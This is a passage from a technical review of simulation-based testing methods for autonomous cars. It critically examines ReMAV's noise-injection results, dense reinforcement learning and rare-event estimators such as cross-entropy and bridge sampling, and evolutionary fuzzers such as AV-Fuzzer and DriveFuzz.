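All tests used Town 3, one of CARLA's maps. In the first scenario, the car drove alone along a straight road. In the second, a pedestrian crossed in front of it, and in the third, it shared a three-way junction with other cars. For each scenario and each kind of noise, Sharif and Marijan ran 50 episodes, each lasting 1,500 steps, or about 200 seconds. On the straight road they used only image noise, because there was no traffic to disturb.

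The evaluation used six measures: the rates of collision with vehicles, objects and pedestrians, the rate of leaving the road, and the times to the first collision and first road departure. It compared ReMAV with random noise, which disturbed the car at about half of all time steps, and with constant noise, which disturbed it at every step.

| | ReMAV | Random noise | Constant noise |
|---|---|---|---|
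| Share of states disturbed | 9.8% | 49.8% | 100% |
| Average failure rate | 34.3% | 11% | 11.2% |
| First collision, pedestrian crossing | 132 s | 181 s | 428 s |
| First collision, three-way junction | 47 s | 2,707 s | 1,483 s |
| First time off the road, pedestrian crossing | 176 s | 1,830 s | 658 s |
| First time off the road, three-way junction | 83 s | 1,997 s | 3,607 s |

On the straight road, no method made the car hit anything. Only ReMAV made it leave the road, which first happened after 16 seconds.

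At the pedestrian crossing, the car mostly failed to brake when the noise came. At the junction, it often slowed down before the crossing point, then seemed unable to select its next action and drove off the road.

Both versions of the paper summarise the results as increases in collisions with vehicles (35%), objects (23%) and pedestrians (48%), and in departures from the road (50%). These figures are percentage-point increases over the undisturbed car's rates, each from the scenario and kind of noise with the largest increase. For example, collisions with pedestrians rose from 0.8% to 48.8%.

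It is unclear what these rates are percentages of. Most of them can't be shares of 50 episodes, because they aren't multiples of 2%. Shares of time steps would fit the description better, since Sharif and Marijan calculate a "percentage of error" within each episode and then average over episodes. But at the pedestrian crossing, the first collision came after 132 of about 200 seconds on average, which leaves too little of the episode for a rate of 48.8%. Without knowing the unit, a reader can't convert the 34.3% into a number of crashes or calculate how much testing each failure took.

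The times to the first collision are easier to interpret. ReMAV caused a collision 57 times as fast as random noise at the junction but only 1.4 times as fast at the pedestrian crossing. The junction figure is less certain because random noise took 2,707 seconds to cause a collision there, and fifty episodes last only about 10,000 seconds. That is enough time for three or four such collisions, or a few more if both kinds of noise are counted.

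These times also exclude preparation, which took up to 8 hours for all three scenarios, or about 2.6 hours each. If later collisions take as long to find as the first, ReMAV recovers its preparation time after about four collisions at the junction and about 200 at the pedestrian crossing, where it saves 48 seconds per collision.

### Failures per share of states disturbed

Sharif and Marijan emphasise that their method needs to disturb few states. Dividing the failure rate by the share of states disturbed gives 3.5 for ReMAV, 0.22 for random noise and 0.11 for constant noise. By this measure, ReMAV is 16 times as efficient as random noise and 31 times as efficient as constant noise.

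The undisturbed car also hit things and left the road. Its efficiency under this measure would be infinite, because 0% of its states were disturbed. Subtracting its failures from each total would fix this, but the ratios would then depend heavily on a small difference between two uncertain rates, as the next calculation shows.

The averages of 34.3%, 11% and 11.2% appear to leave out every category in which a method caused no failures. Averaging the undisturbed car's rates in the same way gives 10%, so random and constant noise each added about one percentage point. If the categories with no failures are included, the average is about 32% for ReMAV, 8% for random noise and 5% for constant noise, compared with 7% for the undisturbed car. ReMAV's average is much higher than the others under either calculation, but including these categories makes the average failure rate slightly lower with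 constant noise than with no noise.

Disturbing fewer states doesn't reduce a test's computing time either. An episode has the same number of time steps whether the tester disturbs one or all of them, and ReMAV must also run its reward model at every step. Disturbing fewer states would be an advantage if it made the failures more plausible. A crash that needs a sensor error at one critical moment may be more likely in real traffic than one that needs errors throughout the drive. But Sharif and Marijan don't calculate how likely any failure is, although the paper's title includes the phrase "likely failure events".

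### What a low reward measures

Sharif and Marijan take a low reward as a sign that the car is not confident in its decision. The formula measures something else. For a given imitator, the best possible discriminator outputs

*D*(*s*, *a*) = *p*_car(*s*, *a*) / (*p*_car(*s*, *a*) + *p*_imitator(*s*, *a*))

where *p*_car and *p*_imitator are the frequencies with which the tested car and the imitator produce that combination of state and action. Putting this into the reward gives

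*R*(*s*, *a*) = log(*p*_car(*s*, *a*) / *p*_imitator(*s*, *a*))

The reward is therefore low when the imitator produces a combination much more often than the car does. *Discriminator Soft Actor Critic without Extrinsic Rewards* (2020), which uses the same formula to train imitators, similarly explains that the reward is positive when the classifier labels a combination as coming from the demonstrations and negative when it labels it as coming from the imitator.

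Suppose the car brakes hard for a pedestrian in 1 of 10,000 time steps, and the clumsier imitator does so in 10 of 10,000. The reward for the car's confident and correct decision is log(0.1), or −2.3. Now suppose the car wavers between two actions whenever it approaches a junction, and the imitator has learned to waver in the same way. The reward is then about 0, although the car's choice of action is uncertain.

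A better imitator also weakens the signal. If the imitator copied the car perfectly, the two frequencies would be equal and the reward would be 0 everywhere. Fu and colleagues reject a plain classifier as a source of rewards for this reason. Their own discriminator has a fixed form,

*D*(*s*, *a*) = exp(*f*) / (exp(*f*) + π(*a*|*s*))

where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the imitator chooses action *a* in state *s*, and *f* is a learned function. When training has fully succeeded, *f* equals the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrated agent chooses that action in that state. This comes much closer to confidence. It would be 0 if the car always chose the same action in a given state, and −2.2 if it chose evenly among all nine. Sharif and Marijan build on this algorithm, but their network outputs *D* directly, so they have no separate *f* to examine.

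The level of the reward also depends on how good the discriminator is. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* points out that the original formula gives negative rewards on average when the discriminator classifies correctly, and modifies it before modelling drivers. Sharif and Marijan instead compare reward levels between scenarios, and conclude from the mostly negative rewards at the three-way junction that the car was least confident there. The threshold at the junction was −10.92. At that value, the discriminator gives odds of about 55,000 to 1 that a pair produced by the tested car came from the imitator. Such a confident mistake may reflect the quality of the discriminator more than the behaviour of the car.

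The results give the confidence interpretation mixed support. The car failed most often at the junction, as expected from the low rewards there. But the straight road had the lowest threshold, −12.05, and although ReMAV added the most noise there, the car hit nothing. It also drove that road perfectly when undisturbed.

Unusual moments could be good targets even if they don't indicate uncertainty. A car that learned to drive by trial and error has had less practice in rare situations, so noise may do more harm there. A low reward might also mean that something has already gone wrong, such as the car drifting out of its lane. In that case the reward model would work more like the failure predictor described earlier, and the noise might be unnecessary.

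Sharif and Marijan could have checked this with the kind of data they already had. The undisturbed car left the road at rates of 21% at the pedestrian crossing and 19% at the junction. If low rewards regularly came shortly before those departures, the reward would predict failures even when no noise was added.

The share of disturbed states suggests a similar problem. If the rewards followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of them would lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, but ReMAV disturbed 9.8% of states. Skewed rewards may explain part of the difference, but a car that has left the road also keeps producing atypical states, and each one triggers more noise. Some of the noise may therefore have resulted from the failures rather than caused them.

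### Why did constant noise cause so few failures?

Constant noise disturbs every state, including all those with low rewards. If a small disturbance at such a moment makes the car fail, constant noise should cause at least roughly as many failures as ReMAV. These are the rates under traffic noise:

| Failure | No noise | Random noise | Constant noise | ReMAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing: hit a pedestrian | 0.8% | 13.0% | 20.0% | 48.8% |
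| Pedestrian crossing: left the road | 21.4% | 19.0% | 0% | 34.3% |
| Junction: hit a vehicle | 5.4% | 11.1% | 0% | about 40% |
| Junction: hit an object | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 21.5% |
| Junction: left the road | 18.9% | 13.3% | 1.0% | 49.8% |

Sharif and Marijan argue that noise is more effective when it targets the states in which the car is uncertain. This explains why ReMAV might beat random noise that misses many of those states, but not why it would beat constant noise, which is applied in all of them. Noise early in an episode could in principle change the car's path so that it never reaches its weak spots, but only if the noise were large enough. Its standard deviation was 0.001, which is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary digital image if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

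In the table, without any noise, the car at the junction had some collisions, and its rate of leaving the road was 19%. Under constant traffic noise, it hit nothing and that rate fell to 1%. It is hard to see why slightly disturbing the other cars would make this one drive so much better, so the campaigns probably differed in some other way, such as the starting positions, the random behaviour of the traffic or the settings of the simulator. If such differences could lower the rate that much, they could also account for part of ReMAV's lead.

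At the two busier sites, the car's failure rates were higher under ReMAV than without disturbance in every category, and usually much higher. This consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because an unnoticed difference between the two campaigns would affect all the categories at once. The paper also gives margins of at most 0.3 percentage points for almost all of its rates. Margins that small would be surprising if they allowed for differences between 50 episodes, and they can't include differences between repeated campaigns, because the paper doesn't report any repeats.

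A fairer baseline would disturb 9.8% of states, chosen at random. This would separate the effects of timing and amount of noise, which the existing baselines change together. The tester could also replay each failed episode without the noise, using the same starting point and random numbers. If the car still crashed, the noise would not be the cause. Since the undisturbed car also failed, the comparison should include that car's time to first collision, which the paper does not report.

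### Comparing ReMAV with painted lines

Sharif and Marijan also compare their figures with those of two earlier methods, without running either on their own car. One comes from *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2019). It searches for black lines that, when painted on the road, make a camera-driven car crash or leave its lane. Most human drivers would take such lines for skid marks or traces of road works.

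The search uses *Bayesian optimisation*, which suits tests that take a long time to run. After each episode, it updates a statistical model of how the position and angle of the lines affect the car, such as how far the car steers to one side. It then tests the pattern with the highest expected improvement over the best one so far. This balances testing patterns that are predicted to do well against testing patterns whose effects are uncertain.

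According to Sharif and Marijan, this Bayesian optimisation search caused object collisions at a rate of 2.5% in 600 episodes, while ReMAV reached 24.9% in 50 episodes at the three-way junction. For leaving the road, the rates were 2.5% and 69.8%. But without any disturbance, their car already hit objects at a rate of 3.5% and left the road at a rate of 18.9% at that junction, both higher than the rates for Bayesian optimisation. The differences may mostly be because one car drove worse than the other, or because the two studies calculated their rates differently.

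ReMAV's test episodes were also longer, at about 200 seconds compared with 20 to 40 seconds for Boloor and colleagues, so they had far more time for something to go wrong.

For the same reason, ReMAV's 166 training iterations on the straight road are not very comparable with the 400 that Bayesian optimisation needed. An iteration is one episode in both cases, but ReMAV's training episodes had 2,000 steps, even more than its test episodes. The 166 also exclude 50 recorded and 20 scored episodes, whereas the 400 include the search for failures. ReMAV caused no collisions on the straight road. Boloor and colleagues also found straight driving comparatively hard to attack, but their optimised lines succeeded there.

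### 925 steps against 4,060

Sharif and Marijan also compare ReMAV with the backward algorithm, which adapts failures found in a simple simulator to a detailed one. They report that ReMAV found its first collision with a pedestrian after 925 simulation steps, compared with 4,060 for the backward algorithm, but the two counts cover different parts of the work.

The 4,060 steps are all that Koren and colleagues ran in the detailed simulator, including those used for learning. They had also run 265,450 steps in a less detailed simulator. ReMAV's 925 steps exclude its preparation. If a third of that preparation belongs to the pedestrian scenario, it adds about 470,000 steps, all in CARLA, which is also a detailed simulator. On this count, ReMAV used more than 100 times as many steps in a detailed simulator as the backward algorithm to reach a first collision. This ratio covers only the first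 collision, so it is no better than the original ratio as a general measure of efficiency.

The two studies also tested different driving agents. Koren and colleagues tested the Intelligent Driver Model, while Sharif and Marijan tested a neural network that drives from camera images. Nobody knows how many steps either method would need on the other study's agent.

Sharif and Marijan add that the 925 steps took about 55 seconds, which does not match their other results. At 1,500 steps in 200 seconds, 925 steps would take 123 seconds, close to the 132 seconds they report elsewhere for the first collision at the pedestrian crossing. They also report 55 seconds as the average time until ReMAV first disturbed the pedestrian in the same scenario. The step count is therefore plausible, and the 55 seconds is probably the time to the first disturbance.

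### Running the methods on the same car

Sharif and Marijan acknowledge these problems in the preprint, writing that the earlier methods "cannot be equally compared" with theirs because the methods have different goals. They also list differences in the cars, inputs, measures and simulation. In the abstract of the 2024 version, they nevertheless state that ReMAV outperforms previous testing frameworks in effectiveness, efficiency and speed. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that ReMAV found failures sooner than random or constant noise did on one car in three scenarios. The reasons for this remain uncertain.

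Settling the wider claim would require running the competing methods on the same car with the same budget. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) did this kind of work for a different method. It replicated and extended a study in which reinforcement learning, combined with a search for several kinds of failure at once, had outperformed random search. No independent replication of ReMAV appears to have been published. One obstacle is that ReMAV needs camera-driven cars in a simulation with several independent agents, and Sharif and Marijan note that testers cannot directly import cars that others have trained in CARLA.

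## Estimating how often a car fails: dense reinforcement learning and rare-event simulation

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) estimates how often a car would fail in ordinary traffic, whereas ReMAV and adaptive stress testing only find ways to make it fail. The method trains the other cars in a simulation to attack the tested car at selected moments. The paper reports that this takes 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer tests than testing in ordinary traffic would.

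### Ordinary traffic with an occasional attacker

The method starts from a *naturalistic traffic model*, a simulation in which the other cars drive as people do. Feng and colleagues built theirs from recordings of human drivers in two University of Michigan programmes, which also supplied the data for their 2021 motorway experiment. Every tenth of a second, the model gives each background car a probability for each of 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 metres per second squared. The simulator draws one manoeuvre per car, so careless driving should occur about as often as in the recordings. They used the traffic simulator SUMO, whose standard driver models were unsuitable because they never crash.

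The test version changes very little of this. At each moment, a *criticality measure*, a deliberately high estimate of the chance of a crash within the next second or so, identifies the most threatening background car and its most dangerous manoeuvre. A neural network then sets ε, the probability that the car makes this manoeuvre. Otherwise it drives normally, and so do all the other background cars.

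Attacks make crashes more frequent, so each crash has to count for less. Its weight is

*W* = ∏ *P*(*uₖ*|*sₖ*) / *q*(*uₖ*|*sₖ*)

where *sₖ* is the traffic situation at time step *k*, *uₖ* is what the background cars do, *P* is the probability of that behaviour in ordinary traffic and *q* is its probability in the test. Steps without a possible attack contribute a factor of 1.

Suppose an ordinary driver would cut in at a given moment with probability 1 in 10,000, and the network sets ε to 0.1. If the cut-in causes a crash, the crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. If the car had passed up the same opportunity once before, that earlier step multiplies the weight by 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11, which raises it to 0.0011. Adding up the weights of all the crashes and dividing by the number of tests gives the crash rate in ordinary traffic.

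In the main simulation, a car drove 400 metres along a two-lane motorway. It crashed 3.2 times per 1,000 tests with attacks and 1.6 times per 10 million tests without them. On average, a crash under attack therefore counted as about 1/20,000 of a crash without attacks.

### Deleting the uneventful moments

The network has to learn which ε makes the estimate vary least from one campaign to the next. Crashes with large weights are what make it vary, so the reward is 0 for an episode without a crash and

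*r* = −*W* × *W_b*

for an episode with one. Here *W* is the weight under the network's current settings and *W_b* is the weight under the settings that produced the training episode. A crash that the current settings make too rare has a large *W* and brings a large penalty. The network can reduce the penalty by attacking more often in such situations.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gets almost nothing from this reward, because nearly every episode returns 0. Even in an episode that ends in a crash, most time steps had no influence on it. At each step, the algorithm estimates how to change the network from the term

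*Q*(*s*, *a*) × ∇π(*a*|*s*) / π(*a*|*s*)

where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability of choosing action *a* in situation *s*, *Q* is the expected reward after that action, and ∇ stands for the effect of small changes to the network. Feng and colleagues call a situation *uncritical* if *Q* has the same value *V* for every action. The average of the term over all actions is then *V* × ∑∇π(*a*|*s*). Probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0, and so does the average. An uncritical situation teaches the network nothing on average, but a single sample from it is rarely exactly zero and adds noise.

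Dense reinforcement learning deletes uncritical situations from the training data and joins each critical moment to the next. Feng and colleagues prove that this leaves the average update unchanged and never increases its variance. If the terms in the update are about equally large in critical and uncritical situations, the variance falls at least in proportion to the data deleted. They expect this condition to hold early in training, when the network's values are still random.

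They compared the two versions on a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight nearest cars and earned a reward for every crash. The dense version discarded 80.5% of episodes completely and 99.3% of all time steps, which would reduce the variance about 140-fold. It learned to cause crashes, while the ordinary version, which differed only in using all the data, made no progress.

The source of the training episodes also affects the crash-rate estimate. Feng and colleagues first generated the episodes with the network's own current settings. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the finished network gave too low an estimate of the crash rate. A network trained this way can avoid penalties by no longer attempting attacks whose crashes carry large weights, and it then gets no more data about those attacks. Feng and colleagues therefore switched to generating episodes with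 a fixed rule that attacks with a probability of 0.01.

### How many tests it took

Testing stopped when the half-width of the confidence interval fell to 0.3 times the estimated crash rate. The reported numbers match a 90% confidence level, which requires about 30 crashes in ordinary traffic, or 43 at 95%.

| Test | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests with trained attackers | Acceleration factor |
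|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated motorway, 2 lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated motorway, 3 lanes, 400 m | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 |
| Simulated motorway, 3 lanes, 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
| Simulated motorway, 3 lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a motorway track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
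| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

The speed-up factors compare the method with testing the same car in ordinary simulated traffic, not with driving on public roads or with a competing search algorithm. For the motorway simulations, Feng and colleagues calculated the number of tests this baseline would need from the Monte Carlo formula. The simulated factors fall between the 500 and the 6,000 of the 2021 experiment, which chose attacks by hand-written rules. The new method improves on that experiment by handling longer drives and more complicated roads.

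On the 400-metre, two-lane road, a 20,000-fold increase in crashes reduced the number of tests needed only 2,100-fold because, as in 2021, the crashes carried unequal weights. With equal weights, about 9,400 tests would have been enough instead of 91,000.

Longer test drives reduce the number of tests needed, but on the three-lane road they raise the total distance from about 18,000 km with 400-metre tests to 45,000 km with 25-km tests. In ordinary traffic, the total stays at around 40 million km whatever the test length.

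To check the estimate, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million tests in ordinary traffic and 3.15 million with attackers. The crash rates agreed, as did the mix of crash types and the speeds at impact. But at 1.6 crashes per 10 million tests, the tests in ordinary traffic produced only about 37 crashes, so their crash rate is uncertain by about 30%. The comparison could reveal a large bias in the overall crash rate but would probably miss a small one, and 37 crashes are too few to check the rarer types closely.

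### A real car among simulated ones

In the track tests, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove at two sites in Michigan. The other cars existed only in the SUMO simulator. A radio link sent their positions to the Lincoln and the Lincoln's position back to the simulator, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The Lincoln's planning software reacted to simulated traffic while the real vehicle steered and braked. Because the other cars' positions arrived by radio, the tests could not show whether the Lincoln would have failed to detect another vehicle.

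The speed-up factors above 100,000 come only from these track tests. Feng and colleagues expected to need around 10,000 laps with the naturalistic traffic model, too many for a university group, so they replaced it with randomised versions of the Intelligent Driver Model and a standard lane-changing formula. The resulting crash rates describe this simplified traffic, and the experiments don't show how much of the extra speed-up comes from the simplification.

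A sample of 156 tests is also small for a weighted estimate. To reach a relative half-width of 0.3, the car must have hit a simulated vehicle in at least roughly 25 of them, about one in six. Stopping as soon as the interval is narrow enough favours samples that happen to contain no heavily weighted crash, and those samples tend to give low estimates.

Mcity, the university centre that operates the urban track, announced that the method makes testing "much cheaper". This may well be true of track time, but the test counts leave out training, which ran on 500 processor cores. A developer could spread that computation over several cars, since the attackers trained for the first simulated car also tested a second one about 1,000 times faster than ordinary traffic did, without retraining.

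### The cross-entropy method

Earlier methods for estimating rare failures had much smaller gains. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) simulated six cars on a 2-km stretch of motorway in California. They trained neural networks to imitate the drivers in recorded traffic by pitting an imitator against a discriminator, much as ReMAV does. For each episode, they randomly drew the other cars' starting positions and speeds, and 404 network weights that determined how those cars drove.

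The *cross-entropy method* searches for a distribution that produces dangerous episodes more often. It draws a batch of episodes, keeps the most dangerous 1%, and adjusts the distribution to make episodes like those more likely. After repeating this many times, it draws a final batch and weights the results. In this experiment, the adjusted traffic boxed in the tested car, and the cars behind it drove 20% faster.

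O'Kelly and colleagues report finding dangerous episodes 2 to 20 times faster than random testing. An episode counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold of between 0.14 and 0.25 seconds. The gain in precision was smaller. For a car that drove without camera images, they report that the variance of the estimate fell 2- to 16-fold, but the standard errors in their results table imply gains from none to about fourfold.

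Learning the distribution for that car took 500,000 simulations, and the estimate took another 100,000. Even a 16-fold reduction in variance would cut the number of simulations only about 2.7-fold, from 1.6 million with random testing to 600,000. With a twofold reduction, random testing would have been faster, because it would have needed only 200,000.

They also give a speed-up of 10 to 300 times *P* over real-world driving, where *P* is the number of processors. With 100 processors, that is 1,000 to 30,000 times, similar to the factors in the *Nature* paper. But most of the speed-up comes from running simulations in parallel and faster than real time, which random testing can also do.

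### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, split a small probability into larger ones that are easier to measure. A probability of 1 in 100,000, for example, is the product of five probabilities of 1 in 10. The method moves in stages from ordinary episodes to failures. At stage *k*, it draws episodes in proportion to

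*p*(*x*) × exp(−βₖ × max(*f*(*x*) − γ, 0))

where *f* is a safety score and an episode fails if its score is γ or lower. At the start β is 0, which gives ordinary traffic. As β grows, safe episodes become rarer in the sample until failures make up a large part of it.

Between stages, the algorithm copies the more dangerous episodes and changes each copy slightly, guided by the direction in which the safety score falls. It then estimates the fraction of probability that remains from one stage to the next. The failure probability is the product of these fractions, with a final correction for the episodes that still pass. Each estimate is accurate only if the two stages overlap, so a neural network first transforms both sets of episodes to resemble the same bell curve. This "neural" step takes few extra simulations.

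In theory, the number of simulations bridge sampling needs grows with the square of log *p*, where *p* is the failure probability, while random testing needs a number proportional to 1/*p*. If *p* falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, random testing needs 100 times as many simulations and bridge sampling about 2.8 times as many.

The driving experiment compared two neural-network drivers in a racing game. Their average scores were nearly the same, 903 and 899, and a score of 150 or less counted as failure. Bridge sampling estimated a clearly lower failure probability for the second driver, roughly 1 in 100,000 compared with 1 in 40,000 for the first. Random testing with the same number of simulations could not distinguish the two probabilities.

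Sinha and colleagues measured precision by the average squared error relative to the true probability. For the two drivers, bridge sampling had errors of 0.23 and 0.12, compared with 1.09 and 0.95 for random testing. Random testing would therefore need about 5 to 8 times as many simulations for the same precision. In their other experiments, the factor ranged from 2.5, for a car climbing out of a valley, to 230, for a simple mathematical function. In the valley experiment, two simpler staged methods did worse than random testing.

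Methods that fit one distribution to a whole sequence of disturbances work less well when episodes are long. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) instead makes each disturbance depend on the system's current state, just as dense reinforcement learning makes ε depend on the state. On four systems, its estimates were more accurate than those of random testing and earlier importance sampling methods.

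### Adapting the test to one car

Attackers trained against one car may miss the weaknesses of another. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) therefore extends dense reinforcement learning to adjust the traffic to the car under test, much as the adaptive scenario library described earlier does.

*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a failure predictor on other agents' failures, uses it to choose tests for a new agent, and updates it with the results as testing proceeds. If many tests are possible, the method retrains the whole neural network after every 5,000 tests. If tests are scarce, it combines three predictors and mainly adjusts how much each one contributes, so it has far fewer parameters to learn.

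They tested this on two games for groups of agents and on a two-legged walking robot, but not on cars. A predictor scores 1 if it ranks every failure above every pass. Retraining with 150,000 tests raised the predictor's score from 0.08 to 0.16 in a pursuit game, from 0.12 to 0.59 in a navigation game and from 0.18 to 0.27 for the robot. With only 10,000 tests, the combination scored 0.15, 0.54 and 0.22, better in all three cases than retraining with the same number of tests. But one of its three predictors had been trained on the tested agent, so the method mostly had to identify which predictor was reliable. A tester with a new car would not have such a predictor.

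In *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a car that reacts to the tested car. The tester can set how aggressive this car is, and so raise the difficulty gradually. However, the aggressiveness setting is not based on how often people drive that way, so the results do not give a failure probability.

### An estimate for simulated traffic

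Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that it agrees on average with the crash rate in their traffic model. Whether it also agrees with the crash rate on real roads depends on the model. If all of a car's crashes begin with a sudden cut-in, and the model produces half as many cut-ins as real traffic does, the estimated crash rate will be half the true rate. Running more tests will narrow the confidence interval but won't correct this error.

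Sinha and colleagues warn that such a gap could make people overconfident in a car. Feng and colleagues' model also covers only other vehicles and the shape of the road, leaving out factors such as weather and roadworks.

One reply is to build better models and compare them with crash records. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) models a roundabout, and its simulated traffic had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 in reality. The types and severity of crashes also resembled those in police reports from 2016 to 2020. This is good evidence that the model is realistic for human drivers at that roundabout, but it doesn't show how people would react to an autonomous car. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that recordings of human traffic contain no information about this.

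O'Kelly and colleagues also argue that a search can find dangerous scenarios even if the traffic model is inaccurate. That helps engineers find faults to repair, but the estimated probability still depends on the model.

### Failures that the sampler misses

Even with a perfect traffic model, an estimate can be far too low if the test distribution misses one kind of failure. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove this for a simple case. Suppose a sensor error follows a bell curve, and the car crashes if the error exceeds 4 standard deviations to the right or 3 to the left. The crash probability is about 1 in 720, and nearly all of it comes from errors to the left. A tester who knows only about the right side centres the test errors on +4, and can therefore miss most of the crash probability.

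Half of the tests now end in a crash. After about 200 tests, the relative half-width reaches 0.3 at 95% confidence, but the estimate is about 1 in 32,000, which is 44 times too low. The method is still mathematically unbiased, because an error beyond −3 would carry an enormous weight. But such an error occurs about once in a trillion tests, so no real campaign would include one.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) adds that standard diagnostic checks can miss the problem. Both it and the 2020 paper include the cross-entropy method among those at risk. The results of O'Kelly and colleagues are consistent with this concern: seven of their eight cross-entropy estimates were lower than those from random testing, two of them by about 2.5 standard errors. The eight estimates are not independent, since the same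 episodes count towards several thresholds, so this pattern suggests bias but does not prove it. For the racing game, Sinha and colleagues reported only the random part of the error, because even two million random episodes did not give them an exact true value. That comparison would therefore not show whether bridge sampling's estimates were systematically too low.

Dense reinforcement learning has some protection, because the background cars can still make every manoeuvre they make in ordinary traffic. But the attacks involve only the car and manoeuvre that the criticality measure selects. Suppose the tested car has another weakness that no attack exploits and that causes a crash in 1 of 10 million tests. A campaign of 91,000 tests has less than a 1% chance of including such a crash. The estimate would then normally stay at the earlier figure of 1.6 crashes per 10 million tests, although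 the true rate would be 2.6. Feng and colleagues could look for such a gap by running 234 million ordinary tests in simulation, but nobody can run that many on a track.

Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper limit on the failure probability instead. They train a classifier to mark out a region that contains every failure, then find the most likely point in each part of it and sample around all these points. If the classifier is poor, the region is too large and the limit is higher than necessary, but still valid. In a later study of autonomous driving, *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), a related method needed 43 times fewer samples than random testing to reach a relative error of 10%. The limit is guaranteed to be valid only if increasing a disturbance never turns a failure into a pass. The sensor example doesn't meet this condition, since the car crashes at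 −3.5 and is safe at 0.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) offers an estimator with an error guarantee that holds for a finite number of samples. Such guarantees generally require a limit on the size of the weights. A tester can set this limit by drawing a fixed share of the tests from ordinary conditions. If that share is 5%, no weight can exceed 1/0.05 = 20.

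Yang and colleagues' experiments show what can happen without random tests. The table gives the share of all failures that their retrained predictor recognised.

| Agent | Before testing | After 150,000 tests, none random | After 150,000 tests, half random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit game | 56% | 10% | 42% |
| Navigation game | 37% | 40% | 67% |
| Walking robot | 41% | 4% | 45% |

In the pursuit game without random tests, the share of flagged cases that actually failed rose from 6% to 35%, so the campaign would have seemed increasingly successful even as the predictor came to miss most failures. Random tests reduced this problem, but they are no faster than ordinary testing at finding the failures the predictor misses. The same is true of the parallel random testing that Uesato and colleagues propose.

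## Evolutionary search and fuzzing of complete driving systems

Software-testing researchers treat a driving system like any other large program. They search for inputs that make it fail and report how many failures they found. They mostly don't model how often other drivers do dangerous things, which they would need to do to estimate how often a car would fail. They usually test complete open-source driving stacks, such as Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, which drove the Lincoln in the Michigan track tests.

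A count of the failures a search finds is easy to produce but hard to interpret, because most of them may be repeats and random tests might have found as many.

### How scenarios evolve

*Evolutionary search* starts with a set of random scenarios and improves them over many generations. The tester first describes each scenario as a list of entries that the algorithm can change. In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, every car except the tested one has a *chromosome* with two entries per second, one for the car's speed and one for its action. The action is to go straight, move to the left lane or move to the right lane. A 20-second scenario with two such cars would have 80 entries.

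Each generation then goes through the same steps:

1. Run every scenario in the simulator.
2. Score each run with a *fitness function*, for instance by how close the tested car came to another.
3. Pick parents at random, favouring high scores. A scenario with a score of 6 might be three times as likely to become a parent as one with a score of 2.
4. Combine parents by *crossover*, for example by exchanging a car between two scenarios.
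5. *Mutate* some entries, for example by raising a car's speed from 10 to 15 metres per second for one second.

Crossover can combine a car that blocks the left lane in one scenario with a car that brakes suddenly in another. Mutation makes small changes that may turn a near miss into a crash. A fuzzer runs a similar loop but relies mainly on mutation.

### AV-Fuzzer, DriveFuzz and MOSAT

AV-Fuzzer (2020) combined evolutionary search with fuzzing. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes it as using a genetic algorithm to find high-risk scenarios, then a local fuzzer to search among them for safety violations. The tool changes the manoeuvres of the other cars and scores scenarios by those cars' distance to the tested car. When its scenarios become too similar, it restarts from new random ones. Many later papers use AV-Fuzzer as a baseline.

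*DriveFuzz* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) widened what a search could change. It varies the route, the vehicles and pedestrians, the weather, and invisible puddles that make the road slippery. If the car completes its route without breaking a rule, DriveFuzz scores how badly it drove, counting signs of recklessness such as hard acceleration, and steers later mutations towards worse driving. Kim and colleagues report 34 bugs, 33 of them new. Of the new ones, 17 were in Autoware, 13 in a simpler driving agent that comes with the CARLA simulator, and 3 in CARLA itself. Bugs are a more useful unit than failures because a developer can fix them, but identifying a bug requires someone to trace a failure to its cause.

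MOSAT (2022) alters individual speeds and actions, as AV-Fuzzer does, but also inserts *motifs*, which are groups of actions that belong together. One mutation can then add a whole manoeuvre that random changes to single seconds would rarely produce. MOSAT also scores scenarios on several objectives at once to get more varied tests.

### Similar totals, different collisions

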